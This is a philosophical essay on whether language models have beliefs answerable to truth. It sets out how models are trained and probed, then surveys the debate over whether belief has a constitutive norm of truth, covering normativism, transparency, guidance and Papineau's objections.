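# Whether learned models have beliefs answerable to truth

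## Belief, correctness and learned models

In *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) briefly define belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. Philosophers use the word for far more than creeds and considered opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the examples of ordinary adults believing that they have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk, things they hardly ever think about. A false belief seems to be a bad one simply because it is false. Philosophers disagree about whether this is part of what a belief is, and their disagreement now bears on language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models answer many factual questions correctly, and users naturally describe them as believing, or even knowing, the answers. Whether any state inside them is a belief depends both on how they work and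 on what a state must be like to count as a belief.

### Truth, accuracy and answerability

Every belief has a content and an attitude. The content is what the state represents as being so. It is normally a proposition, which is roughly whatever a sentence expresses; "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. In the terms of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, the content of someone's belief that the earth moves is that the earth moves. The attitude is the way a person holds the content. One person may believe that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, another may hope so, and a novelist may merely imagine it, but the content is the same. Knowing what a state represents is therefore not enough to tell whether it is a belief. Belief also comes in degrees, which philosophers call credences and write as numbers from 0 to 1.

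Being true, being usually accurate and being answerable to truth are different properties that are easily confused. A state is true when its content matches the facts. This can happen by luck, and without belief. If a detective supposes for the sake of argument that the butler did it, and the butler did do it, the supposition is true. Accuracy is how often, or how closely, a state or set of states matches the facts. Counting hits and misses measures accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the misses were failures of any kind. A state is answerable to truth when being false is enough to make it a failure.

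Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) illustrate answerability to truth with an example in *Are Language Models Rational?*. Someone who imagines that she is the head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake if she isn't. If she believes it, her belief is defective, even if it makes her more confident in the kitchen. Philosophers call this kind of standard a correctness norm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* places belief between knowledge and imagining in its relation to truth. Only truths can be known, while imagining something false is not a mistake. A belief can be false, but it is then defective.

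Whether a state is answerable to truth does not depend on how accurate it is. An astrologer's beliefs about next week may be nearly all false, but they are still beliefs, and their falsity counts against them. A daydreamer's daydreams may mostly come true by coincidence, perhaps making them more accurate than the astrologer's beliefs. They are still not beliefs, because none of them would have been defective had it not come true.

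The quickest argument that language models have beliefs starts from their correct answers. On this argument, a large model knows that Paris is the capital of France because it reliably gives that answer, and since knowing something involves believing it, the model has beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues find this too simple, since people can learn about the world from a thing that knows nothing. A reader can learn from a dictionary, though it is doubtful that the dictionary knows anything, and a walker can learn from tracks in the snow which animals have recently passed, though the snow certainly does not know. Neither the dictionary nor the snow believes anything, but both carry information, in the sense that their condition depends on how things are elsewhere and someone suitably placed can use it to work out how those things are.

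Errors show the difference more clearly than successes do. If a prankster presses a carved wolf's paw into the snow, a walker who concludes that a wolf came by is mistaken, but the snow is not. The dictionary is a slightly harder case, because a wrong entry is an error. Its editors meant the entries to be right, and in a sense that makes each entry answerable to truth. The entry is still not a belief, because the dictionary does nothing with it, so answerability may be necessary for belief but is hardly sufficient.

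### How developers train a language model, and how researchers look inside it

A neural network is a large arrangement of simple computing units in layers, with a numerical weight on each connection between units. Training means adjusting the weights, a little at a time, so as to reduce a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the network does on some task. For a language model, as Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the task is to predict text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point the model computes a probability for every possible next token given the ones before it:

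P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", a trained model may give most of the probability to "be". The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that probability was 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; if it was 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss, and over trillions of words its probabilities come close to matching the patterns in the text.

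This loss does not depend on whether the training text is true. If the text contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the loss at the last word falls as the probability of "Sydney" rises, just as it would if the sentence were correct. The model will probably still end up favouring Canberra, because most texts that name the capital say Canberra.

A model that has had only this training is called a pre-trained model. It continues text plausibly but is not much use in conversation. Developers then train it further, which is called fine-tuning. They may begin with examples of good answers to requests. A widely used later step is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's outputs, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings. The developers then adjust the first model's weights so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings.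 Hofweber and colleagues stress that raters can reward quite different qualities, such as helpfulness, brevity, elegance or truthfulness. Developers also train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The chatbots people use are all fine-tuned, so an argument about pre-trained models may not apply to them.

A trained model's weights stay fixed while it processes a sentence, but its activations, the numbers its units produce, change with the input. In the standard design, the transformer, each token starts as a list of numbers (a vector), and every layer revises the vector by mixing in information from other tokens. In the usual kind of model, information flows only forward through the sentence. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* illustrates this with "The earth is round", where the vector for "round" can draw on the whole sentence but the vector for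 "The" contains nothing about the later words. If the model computes and stores anything like a judgement on the whole sentence, the vector for "round" is a sensible place to look for it.

Researchers have three main ways of looking for representations inside a model, which a grammatical example can illustrate. Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", a good model gives more probability to "are" than to "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Researchers can then ask whether some internal state represents the subject as plural.

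- A probe is a separate classifier that researchers train to read a property from the activations. In the notation of Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, if f is the model and fₗ(x) is its activation at layer l for the input x, then the probe is a function g that takes fₗ(x) and returns a guess about some property z, here singular or plural. Researchers train it on sentences where they know the answer and test it on new ones.
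- An intervention is a deliberate change to the activations or weights, made to see what effect it has. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which researchers erased the information about number from a model's activations, after which the model became worse at choosing the right verb.
- Circuit analysis traces which components of the network produce the output, and by what steps. For verb agreement this means finding the parts that pick up the number of "keys" and pass it along to the place where the model predicts the verb.

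Probes and interventions test different things. Belinkov's main warning about probes is that the probe and the model are separate systems, so a successful probe shows that information is present but not whether the model uses it. Tracks in snow carry information in roughly this sense too. An intervention can show that the model's behaviour depends on the information. But Millière and Buckner point out that even a probe and an intervention together do not establish that a state can be correct or incorrect about anything. That also requires a theory of what the state is supposed to do.

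### The central argument

With these pieces in place, the case against belief in language models takes three lines.

1. Belief is by its nature answerable to truth.
2. The internal states of a language model are answerable only to its training objective.
3. So no internal state of a language model is a belief.

The phrase "by its nature" makes the opening premise a claim about a constitutive norm, a norm that a state must be subject to in order to be the kind of state it is. Normativism is the view that belief has such a norm of correctness. The usual comparison is with chess, whose rules make certain movements of the pieces count as moves in the game. Someone who knocks a bishop sideways while dusting the board has not made an illegal move, because she is not playing. Similarly, a normativist holds that a state nobody could fault for being false is not a belief.

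Hofweber and colleagues, who set out the argument in detail for pre-trained models, grant that a model's states may represent the world beyond text. The argument concerns whether those states are beliefs. Suppose some activation represents Canberra as the capital of Australia. If its only function is to help predict the next token, then its success depends on how good the prediction is, and its truth matters only through its effect on prediction. Like a supposition, it would be a representation but not a belief.

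Hofweber and colleagues accept this conclusion for pre-trained models in general but think that fine-tuned ones might well have beliefs. Hernandez Flowerman applies it more widely, arguing that the structure of language models prevents them from having beliefs if belief has a constitutive norm, even on views that treat this norm as trivial or purely conceptual.

Either way, the conclusion is that the norm does not apply to the models, rather than that they violate it. A person who believes both that Paris is in France and that it is not is irrational, because the norm of consistency applies to her and she violates it. A toaster is arational, because norms of rationality do not apply to it. A toaster that burns the bread still fails by the standard for toasters, and a model state that leads to bad predictions fails by the standard for predictors, but neither failure is a false belief. Mistakes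 alone therefore cannot show whether a model is irrational or arational. If a model answers "yes" when a user asks whether Paris is in France and "no" when the user rephrases the question, it might be an irrational believer or a system with no beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues accordingly treat whether the norms apply to language models as a philosophical question, separate from the empirical question of how well the models comply.

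A defender of belief in language models can respond in three ways. One is to deny that belief is by nature answerable to truth. A reductive functional account explains belief in terms of causes, effects, dispositions or functions, and takes no normative term as basic. On such an account, a state might be a belief because it responds to evidence, combines with other states in inference and guides what the system does. Calling a belief "correct" may then mean only that it is true. The training objective is no longer an obstacle, and whether any state in a model fills this role becomes a largely empirical question. But the account needs some other way to distinguish believing from pretending, since, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, pretence and acceptance also dispose people to act as if something were so.

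One can instead keep normativism and deny that a model's states answer only to the objective of predicting text. Human ratings that reward truthfulness are the obvious candidate for a further standard. Hofweber and colleagues add two other candidates, cameras that connect a model to its surroundings and training text that developers selected because it is true (text that merely happens to be true is not enough). Millière and Buckner give a related warning against the "redescription fallacy", which assumes that because developers pre-trained a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. They are right that this inference fails, but its failure shows only that a model may have abilities nobody trained for directly. A defender of the central argument can agree and still hold that the states behind those abilities answer only to the standard set in training.

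The remaining option is to accept that a false belief is a failure and explain the failure by function. A heart that does not pump is defective because its function is to pump, even though nobody set a rule for it to follow. On the standard account, a thing's proper function is whatever its predecessors were selected for doing. If a state has the function of registering that something is so, it misrepresents when it occurs and the thing is not so, by its own standard and not merely an observer's. This would ground answerability to truth in ordinary causal history, which is attractive for machines because training is itself a kind of selection. But the account does not by itself settle whether learned models have beliefs answerable to truth, because that depends on what training selected their states for. A state selected for helping to produce true answers may be answerable to truth, but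 by the same reasoning, if training selected the state for helping to predict text, its function is to predict text.

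## What the norm of truth for belief says

Philosophers who claim that belief is by nature answerable to truth usually start from a principle that almost nobody disputes: a belief is correct if and only if it is true. The principle implies little by itself, and as Shackel points out in *The Nought Belief Paradox* (2014), it would be trivial if "correct" only meant "true". To get a norm from it, philosophers have to say what follows from a belief's being correct or incorrect. It might be that people ought to have correct beliefs, that they are permitted to have only correct ones, or that incorrect beliefs are bad as beliefs. Philosophers have mostly tried "ought", but a norm of that kind has proved surprisingly hard to word.

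### Rules about what to believe

The obvious rule runs in both directions. For any person S and any proposition p:

*S ought to believe that p if and only if p is true.*

Bykvist and Hattiangadi (2007), in *Does thought imply ought?*, argue that no rule of this kind can be right. Swindlehurst, in *The Knowledge Norm of Belief*, presents their case by splitting the rule in two. The first half requires S to believe p whenever p is true. Nobody could comply, because there are infinitely many truths and some are too complex for anyone to grasp, and most philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can". Under the second half, S ought to believe p only if p is true, which places no requirement on S. If p is false, it follows that she has no duty to believe it, but that doesn't make believing it wrong, just as having no duty to wear a hat doesn't make it wrong to wear one.

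Putting the "ought" in front of the whole rule doesn't help. On that version, S ought to make it the case that she believes p if and only if p is true. This requires only that the two go together, so even when p is true, it doesn't follow that she ought to believe p.

Ralph Wedgwood, one of the main defenders of the norm, restricts the rule to propositions that a person has actually thought about:

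*For any p that S considers, she ought to believe p if and only if p is true.*

People consider few propositions and can grasp the ones they consider, so the problem of too many truths goes away. Bykvist and Hattiangadi reply with a different kind of truth:

*It is raining and nobody believes that it is raining.*

Suppose it is raining, but everyone is indoors with the curtains drawn and has no view about the weather. The sentence "It is raining and nobody believes that it is raining" is then true, so if S considers it, the restricted rule requires her to believe it. But to believe it she must believe that it is raining, which makes the sentence false and ends her obligation. Philosophers call such propositions blindspots. They can be true and people can believe them, but never both at once. Bykvist and Hattiangadi hold that if a person ought to do something, it must be possible for her to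 do it while she is still obliged to. The restricted rule breaks this principle.

Wedgwood, in *The Right Thing to Believe* (2013), replies to the objection and also extends the norm to degrees of belief. Whether or not the reply works, the rain sentence is a counterexample to a rule that is supposed to cover every proposition, but only because the rule requires people to believe truths. A rule that only prohibited false beliefs would avoid the problem, since S could comply by not believing the sentence.

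Many philosophers do want a one-way rule. Nishi Shah and David Velleman, as Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof report in *The transparent failure of norms* (2019), write that you ought to believe that p only if p is true. Read strictly, this is the half of the two-way rule that asks nothing of anyone. Shah and Velleman intend it as a permission, and Whiting, in *Should I Believe the Truth?*, says so in the wording:

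*S may believe that p if and only if p is true.*

Whiting argues for "may" on the grounds that correct actions are often optional. It is correct to move a rook horizontally in chess, but a player who moves it vertically, or moves another piece, has done nothing wrong. But a player ought not to make an incorrect move. The rule therefore leaves people free to believe truths and prohibits them from believing falsehoods. Whiting thinks this solves the problem of truths nobody could believe. Saying that someone may believe something means only that it is not the case that she ought not to, which is harmless even if she couldn't believe it. Wei (2019), however, argues in *The Permissible Norm of Truth and "Ought Implies Can"* that the permission faces a problem analogous to the one facing the obligation.

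Blindspots leave a slight oddity. When the rain sentence is true, S may believe it, but if she does, she has a belief she may not have. Whiting's fallback is to limit the rule to propositions that a person can believe truly. Each half of the rain sentence passes this test, but it doesn't follow that S may believe both, because permissions don't add up. If Isabel may marry Caspar and may marry Gilbert, it doesn't follow that she may marry both.

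A more general complaint, which Whiting recognises, is that a person could comply with the permission perfectly by believing nothing. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof add that being permitted to believe p does not settle whether one will believe it. These are serious complaints if the norm is meant to explain how people make up their minds. Whiting answers that other norms, such as those about evidence, can help explain this. The complaints matter much less for the argument about language models, which needs only the claim that being false is enough to make a belief a failure. The permissive rule already includes that claim.

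Swindlehurst would replace truth with knowledge. The simplest rule of this sort, that S ought to believe p if and only if she knows p, fails quickly. Anyone who knows something already believes it, so nobody could break the requirement to believe what she knows. He defends a more careful version:

*For any p that S considers, she ought to believe p if she is in a position to know it, and ought not to believe p otherwise.*

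Roughly, S is in a position to know something if she would know it were she to believe it. Nobody is ever in a position to know the rain sentence, because believing it would make it false. So S ought not to believe it, which seems right. But this notion of being in a position to know requires an unusual logic. In an example that Swindlehurst takes from Sven Rosenkranz, a bougainvillea in full view has exactly seven blossoms, a storm is about to hit it, and the only person nearby knows that she will never count them. She is in a position to know that there are seven blossoms, and also in a position to know that nobody will ever know this. But she is not in a position to know both, since knowing the number would make the other claim false. The standard logics of knowledge don't allow for this, and Swindlehurst leaves open what should replace them.

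The knowledge rule is stricter than the truth rules. Someone who happens to read the right time off a stopped clock has a true belief but does not know the time, so her belief satisfies the rule that permits only true beliefs but breaks the knowledge rule. A false belief breaks both rules, because nobody can know what is false, so beliefs are answerable to truth on either rule.

### Four things that "norm" can mean

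All these rules are worded like instructions, but it is not obvious that anyone could follow them. *Contextualism and the truth norm* presents a version of this objection in which Bernard's glass contains petrol, so the two-way rule says he ought to believe that it does. But he has no access to that truth, so it cannot guide him. Schnurr (2017), in *The Unruly Mind*, an Oxford thesis on norms of belief, reports a related argument from Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss. To follow the rule "believe p only if p is true", a person must first form a view about whether p is true. That view is itself a belief, so the rule applies to it too, and so on without end.

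One response is that people follow the truth rule indirectly, by attending to evidence. Another is that the norm is not an instruction. "Norm" can mean at least four things in this debate, and each requires something different of whatever it applies to.

A prescription tells an agent what to do, or what she may or must not do. Breaking it is her failure, and others can blame her for it. An evaluative standard only sorts things into better and worse. A blunt knife is a bad knife, but it hasn't broken a rule. Schnurr uses animals to show how far the two differ. It sounds fine to say that a bird erroneously believed a poisonous berry to be edible, but odd to say that the bird ought not to believe it. Yet people readily say that a spy ought not to believe the phone line is secure when someone has tapped it. The berry case suggests that a belief can be mistaken without anyone breaking a rule,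 which matters for any creature or machine that is a poor candidate for blame.

An aim sets a standard for the person who has it. If Frank goes out to buy organic aubergines and comes home without any, he has failed, but only by the standard his aim set. That standard would not have applied to him if he hadn't wanted aubergines. Some philosophers think that believing involves such an aim, and that a false belief fails because the believer was trying to believe only what is true.

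A function, such as the heart's function of pumping, also sets a standard, even if nobody is aiming at anything. Schnurr treats this as a thin kind of evaluation, because sorting mobile phones into working and broken ones involves judging them, while sorting rocks into igneous and non-igneous does not. David Papineau, who explains belief in biological terms, doubts that functions create norms in any serious sense, because nothing follows from them about what anyone ought to do. They disagree partly about the word "norm". Both accept that a thing can fail to perform its function, and neither thinks that such a failure alone deserves blame.

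None of this makes a norm constitutive. Schnurr gives the example of a country whose dictator hates vases that are not purple and has outlawed them. Vases there ought to be purple, but if his sister overthrows him and prefers yellow, the rule changes and what a vase is stays the same. The norm that a vase should hold water is different because it is part of what a vase is. A constitutive norm of belief would likewise have to be part of what a belief is.

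### What a system must be like to fall under the norm

Schnurr argues against four views on which belief has a norm of truth. Most philosophers use the name "normativism" for only two of these, state and conceptual normativism. She also applies it to the other two, intentional teleologism and teleo-functionalism, because on these views too the norm follows from what belief is.

State normativism holds that being subject to the norm is essential to the mental state of belief. Its defenders usually take the norm to be a prescription, but they need not require the believer to understand it. Nick Zangwill, for instance, says his version can allow that animals and small children have beliefs, though they have no conception of themselves as reasoners. But the norm must make some difference to how the state comes about. On Wedgwood's version, a state is a belief only if rational dispositions, such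 as a tendency to respond to evidence, have played some part in producing it.

It is hard to say how large a part rational dispositions must play in producing a belief. Schnurr imagines a woman, Molly, who believes that her husband has coughed for twenty nights in a row. If Molly counted the nights but dreamt one of them, her belief came mostly from rational dispositions. In another version, she hears him tonight but remembers little about the other nights. She has read that one should see a doctor after nineteen nights, and she thinks a doctor would immediately stop the irritating noise. In this version, rational dispositions contributed very little to her belief. A threshold that excluded this second belief would also exempt it from the norm, which is awkward because the belief is so badly formed.

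Conceptual normativism holds that the norm is part of the concept of belief, so that to think of a state as a belief is to think of it as something that ought to be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with the concept of a bachelor, since nobody can properly think of someone as a bachelor without thinking of him as unmarried. Claims about the nature of a thing are different, since people can have the concept of water without knowing that water is H₂O. So the norm first constrains whoever describes a system as believing something. A person who says that a dog believes there is food in the bowl must be ready to count the belief as incorrect if the bowl is empty, but the dog needs no concept of belief. Shah and Velleman argue that someone who deliberates about whether to believe something uses the concept of belief herself, and so must accept the norm and be moved by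 it.

Intentional teleologism defines believing p as holding p as true with the aim of doing so only if p is true. Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen, its main recent defender, compares believing with concealing something, which involves the goal that someone not find it. In the primary cases, the believer must actually have the intention, and it must influence whether she holds p as true. Schnurr observes that a man on a fishing trip who also hopes to see some birds is not thereby birdwatching. Similarly, a wish to be right that merely accompanies a state would not make it a belief.

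Requiring an intention seems to exclude most ordinary beliefs, which people acquire without intending anything. Steglich-Petersen therefore counts other states as beliefs by extension if they are to some degree conducive to the aim a deliberate believer would have. Schnurr objects that a state doesn't have an aim just because it is conducive to it. Someone who plays the violin badly to discourage her grandmother from making her learn it is not practising, even if her playing improves. Velleman's earlier account did not require an intention, since the mechanisms that regulate a person's beliefs for truth could supply the aim without her knowledge.

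Teleo-functionalism defines belief as the attitude whose proper function is to represent what is true. For an attitude to have this function, processes of the relevant kind must have tended to produce true beliefs in the past, and must exist now because they did. The believer need not understand the norm, follow it or intend anything, and a particular belief need not be working properly. A trait does not acquire a function by becoming common through luck. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hurricane kills all but ten birds on an island, and the survivors all happen to be dark. Their descendants will be mostly dark too, but the colour acquires no function from the event because it was not selected for anything it did.

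An argument that a language model has no beliefs because it cannot understand the norm of truth, or cannot intend to comply with it, would therefore not count against teleo-functionalism.

| View | Must it understand the norm? | Must the norm guide it? | Must it intend to believe truly? | Must it have a history of selection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State normativism | No | To some extent, on Wedgwood's version | No | No |
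| Conceptual normativism | Only if it deliberates about what to believe, on Shah and Velleman's version | Only when it deliberates, on the same version | No | No |
| Intentional teleologism | No, though it presumably needs some grasp of truth | Its aim must help to shape the belief | Yes, in the primary cases | No |
| Teleo-functionalism | No | No | No | Yes |

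## Whether belief is normative by nature

A rule can apply to only one kind of thing without being part of that thing's nature, just as the dictator's law was not part of what a vase is. Perhaps marbles ought to go into the box labelled "blue marbles" if and only if they are blue. This rule applies only to marbles, but nobody would mention it when explaining what a marble is. Schnurr uses the example to show that finding a norm unique to belief would not be enough. A normativist also has to show that the norm is part of the nature of belief, or at least of the concept. The main attempts to show this start from the word "correct", the way people make up their minds, the contrast between belief and imagination, and the tendency of believers to respond to evidence.

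### The word "correct"

Ralph Wedgwood's version of the argument from correctness runs roughly as follows.

1. A belief is correct if and only if it is true.
2. "Correct" is a normative word.
3. So belief has a norm of truth.
4. Norms of this kind are essential to the states they apply to.
5. So it is part of the nature of belief to have a norm of truth.

The usual objection is that "correct" has two meanings. A correct answer is a true one, while the correct clothes for a funeral are the appropriate ones. Schnurr supports this with tests for ambiguity. "The colours and the feathers are light" sounds wrong because "light" has to mean both "pale" and "not heavy", and it sounds just as wrong to say that a job applicant had "the correct resume format and belief". One can also say without contradiction that a rude guest's remark about how tired the hostess looked was correct but not correct.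 If "correct" means "true", the first premise is trivial and nothing normative follows from it. If it means "appropriate", the second premise is fine but the first needs an argument.

Wedgwood replies that "correct" can't mean "true", because it is a misuse of language to call a sentence or a proposition correct. This is not very convincing, since people often call statements and answers correct. Whiting's reply is better. He seems to allow that the word can mean "true" but says it also has a normative meaning. The first premise then has to hold for the normative meaning, and Schnurr thinks it doesn't. It seems fine to say that someone was correct to believe an animal was a zebra, even though it was a painted mule, or that someone is incorrect to believe a lift is safe in a fire, even if it turns out to be safe.

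A normativist can answer that these remarks assess how the person arrived at the belief, and that the visitor who took the mule for a zebra reasoned well but still got something wrong. This description is natural, but it assumes that a false belief is a failure, which the appeal to the word "correct" was supposed to establish.

The fourth line of argument also faces an objection. Wedgwood argues that the norm that a belief is correct if and only if it is true is essential to belief, partly because it is necessarily true. Schnurr replies that, if so, it is just as necessary that a believed proposition is true if and only if the belief in it is correct. But making beliefs correct is hardly part of the nature of propositions, since propositions could presumably exist in a world without believers.

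### Asking whether to believe

Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, argue that normativism best explains a feature of deliberation about belief that they call transparency. When a president asserts that Iraq is harbouring weapons of mass destruction, a listener who asks herself "Should I believe that?" will at once find herself asking whether Iraq has the weapons, and her answer will settle what to believe. Assuming and imagining lack this feature, because a person who has settled whether something is true may still wonder whether to assume it for the sake of an argument.

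1. A person who deliberates about whether to believe p can settle the matter only by settling whether p is true.
2. The fact that beliefs tend to follow evidence does not explain this.
3. It would make sense if the concept of belief included the standard that a belief is correct if and only if it is true, because anyone who asked whether to believe p would already be applying that standard.
4. So the concept of belief probably includes the standard.

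The argument for the second premise starts from cases of wishful thinking. If a state had to follow the evidence strictly to be a belief, wishful beliefs would not be beliefs. If it only had to follow the evidence loosely, a person deliberating should be able to let her own interests count a little, and it seems that she can't. On Shah and Velleman's account, the standard controls her thinking only while she is using the concept of belief, so wishes can influence her beliefs at other times.

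Schnurr doubts that the question whether to believe something always gives way to the question whether it is true. In her example, Henry has lost his home and is staying with his brother, and he keeps seeing signs that his brother takes drugs and is having an affair. Out of loyalty, Henry decides that he should not believe such things, and he avoids asking whether they are true. Shah and Velleman could set aside cases in which a person ends up with no view, and claim only that someone choosing between believing p and believing not-p must go by which is true. But someone choosing between guessing p and guessing not-p also goes by which seems true. Schnurr concludes that transparency either has exceptions or is not special to belief.

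She also raises Conor McHugh's objection that people can accept a norm and still be moved by considerations that don't bear on it. Anyone who understands promising knows that people ought to keep their promises, but a swindler can decide to make a promise because he means to break it. If the concept of belief were normative in the same way, people should sometimes be able to knowingly defy the norm by believing against the evidence.

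Shah and Velleman could answer with their claim that mentally affirming something counts as a judgement only if the person is aiming to get its truth value right. Someone who affirms p without regard to whether it is true is telling herself a story or making a conjecture, so there is no such thing as a defiant judgement. This explains why belief differs from promising, but it does so by appeal to the person's aim. Shah and Velleman say that whether someone has the goal of accepting only truths is a descriptive matter, so it is unclear what the norm still explains. Sullivan-Bissett, writing alone, considers an aim, a norm and a function as possible explanations of transparency.

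A rule that permits people to believe truths without requiring them to avoids the problems with "ought", but Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof argue that it is too weak to explain transparency. Under such a rule, a person might still decline to believe something because the belief would be painful or disloyal, so the question whether to believe it should stay open even after she has settled that it is true.

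Even if the argument from transparency succeeded, it would show something only about the concept of belief. Shah and Velleman accept that perception produces beliefs in people who are not thinking about belief, and the argument would not show that those states are normative by nature.

### Imagining, guessing and believing

The argument from difference is simpler. Believing, assuming and imagining all involve regarding something as true. Shah and Velleman point out that assuming p disposes a person to behave as if p were true, much as believing it does, and that imagining p may too. A person's behaviour therefore doesn't always reveal which attitude she has. But a belief is defective if it is false, unlike an imagining. So, on this argument, the norm of truth is at least part of what distinguishes belief from imagining.

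Imagining is a convenient choice for this purpose, so Schnurr tests the argument on guesses, suspicions, estimates and conjectures, which are closer to belief. A false guess is a wrong guess, and the prize at a fair goes to the correct estimate. People may even talk about correctness more often in these cases than with belief. Her Google search returned about 193,000 results for "correct guess" and 77,800 for "correct belief". So if truth is the standard for belief, it seems to be the standard for guesses too, and a norm of truth cannot distinguish them.

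A normativist might reply that falsity matters more in a belief than in a guess. Schnurr agrees, but she doesn't think a normativist can include this in a definition of belief. Some creatures could have beliefs and never guess, so being worse than a false guess can't be part of what a false belief is. A normativist might instead grade each attitude separately, so that a false belief is, say, a violation of degree 10 and a false guess one of degree 5. But then people would do best to avoid belief and stick to guessing. To prevent this, the norms would also have to require true beliefs. By the same reasoning they would require true guesses, and Schnurr thinks nobody can believe and guess the same thing at once. A knowledge norm does better, since nobody can come to know something just by guessing it.

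The argument from difference also has a more basic gap. If a false belief is worse than a false daydream, some other difference between the two states presumably explains why. For instance, people rely on their beliefs more than on their daydreams to decide what to do. The difference in norms would then follow from an ordinary psychological difference, and a definition of belief could mention that difference and leave out the norm.

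### Rational dispositions

Wedgwood later gave a different argument, which starts from what believers tend to do.

1. Having beliefs is a matter of having certain dispositions, such as a tendency to believe what one sees in good light.
2. The dispositions essential to belief are rational ones.
3. Nobody can say what makes a disposition rational without using normative terms.
4. So belief is normative.

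Wedgwood supports the second premise by imagining a perfectly rational being who has the same concepts and kinds of attitude as ordinary people. She has no irrational dispositions, so her rational dispositions must explain why she has beliefs. The third premise depends on defeaters, which are reasons not to rely on one's evidence. If a wall looks red to someone who knows that a red lamp is shining on it, that person should not conclude that it is red. A rational disposition to believe what one sees must therefore include an exception for defeaters, and Wedgwood thinks that "defeater" is a normative notion.

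Schnurr rejects both premises. On her account, a person has one disposition to believe that the wall is red when it looks red, and another to suspend judgement when she knows about the lamp. In this case the second overrides the first. Neither disposition has to contain an exception for defeaters, and the account fits experience, since people do feel some pull towards believing that the wall is red. Schnurr also argues that the example of the rational being shows only that belief does not require irrational dispositions. The dispositions essential to belief might be neither rational nor irrational. A very simple creature that had only one attitude at a time might form it in perception and act on it without being rational or irrational.

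Schnurr also describes a creature called Defins, who responds to evidence but not to defeaters. She gives up her belief that something is red if it looks blue when she picks it up, but not if she finds that a red lamp is lighting it. She trusts people she knows sometimes lie, but not people she knows always lie. Defins seems to have many beliefs, some of them badly formed, but if rational dispositions must be sensitive to defeaters, Wedgwood's premises imply that she has no beliefs at all.

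Wedgwood could require less rationality of beliefs. Even Glüer and Wikforss, who oppose normativism, say that intuitively there must be some limit to how irrational a state can be and still count as a belief. That is plausible, but the limit may only be on how unresponsive to evidence the state can be, and responsiveness to evidence is a descriptive matter, even if people also praise it.

### Whether a norm of truth can guide anyone

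Glüer and Wikforss's own objection is the regress mentioned earlier, in which a person must already have a view about p before she can apply the rule "believe p only if p is true". They direct it at philosophers who treat the norm as a prescription. They say that a rule guides someone only if it helps explain what she does, not if she merely happens to comply. Schnurr gives the example of a person who tries to avoid coffee after six because she has a rule against it. Even if she never complies, because a demon pours coffee down her throat every night at seven, she is following the rule, since it influences her decisions. Glüer and Wikforss hold that the truth norm cannot influence belief formation in this way.

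Steglich-Petersen accused Wikforss and Glüer of confusing the conditions under which the norm recommends a belief with the state of mind a person needs to apply it. They restated the argument in *The Truth Norm and Guidance* (2010) and denied the confusion. In *The No Guidance Argument* (2013), he accepted their denial but objected that they still took too narrow a view of how a norm can influence behaviour.

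Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, gives an example of the wider kind of influence. He rejects normativism but thinks this objection to it fails. Someone who wants to avoid false beliefs can adopt rules such as "believe p only if your informants are experts", and she can check whether they are experts before she has any view about p. This seems enough to show that the truth norm can influence people. It does not show that the norm must influence anyone who has beliefs, because a person might follow the same rules for money or reputation. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof also argue that the permissive norm's failure to explain transparency undermines the most plausible account of how it guides belief.

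A normativist could give up guidance and say only that the norm applies to believers, whether or not it influences them. Papineau replies that this is too weak. Perhaps people always ought to avoid false beliefs because such beliefs always do some harm. That norm of truth would apply to every believer but reveal nothing about the nature of belief. He therefore thinks normativists need the norm to affect how believers think, which brings them back to guidance.

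### False beliefs that do no harm

Papineau agrees that people often ought to avoid false beliefs. Doctors have a moral duty to find out which treatments work, and he wants to know when Tottenham Hotspur are playing. But he does not think this requires a special kind of norm for belief, any more than the duty to drive carefully requires a special kind of norm for cars. He sees nothing wrong with a false belief that has no bad consequences for anyone, such as one about the names of the kings of ancient Assyria or the number of blades of grass on his lawn.

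Papineau also describes John, who has an untreatable cancer that is common in his family. A simple test would detect it, but John feels well, is confident that he doesn't have the disease and never takes the test. His false belief spares him much distress, and Papineau stipulates that it makes no practical difference to anyone. Papineau says that John has done nothing wrong. If there were a special duty not to believe falsely, it would have to be weighed against the distress, and Papineau cannot see how anyone could decide how much weight to give it.

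Many people will still feel that something has gone wrong with John's belief. Papineau answers that "incorrect" here just means "false", and he compares calling a belief incorrect to evaluating a chess move. Moving the queen may be a player's best move, but if she doesn't care about winning, and winning would badly upset her opponent, it doesn't follow that she ought to make that move.

The comparison does not entirely help Papineau. A player who has good reason to leave her queen where it is has still made a weaker move by the standards of chess. Similarly, John's belief might be a failure as a belief even though John has done nothing wrong. Papineau's own theory leaves room for this, since he thinks the function of beliefs is to fit the world so that a person's desires can select actions that will satisfy them. He insists that no duty follows from a function. For example, certain human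 hormones evolved to make people aggressive in competition, but it doesn't follow that people ought to be aggressive. His arguments count heavily against a duty to believe only truths, but hardly at all against the weaker claim that a false belief is a failure of some kind.

### Animals, infants and delusions

Animals and small children are a problem for normativists who want a demanding norm. Schnurr gives the example of a rabbit that believes there is a fox on the left when it smells one there, and stops believing it when it sees that there isn't. The rabbit cannot consider whether tiredness has dulled its sense of smell. An adult human who ignored such a reason for doubt would deserve criticism. If that criticism comes from a norm in the nature of belief, the same norm should apply to the rabbit's belief, but it seems absurd to require a rabbit to consider such reasons.

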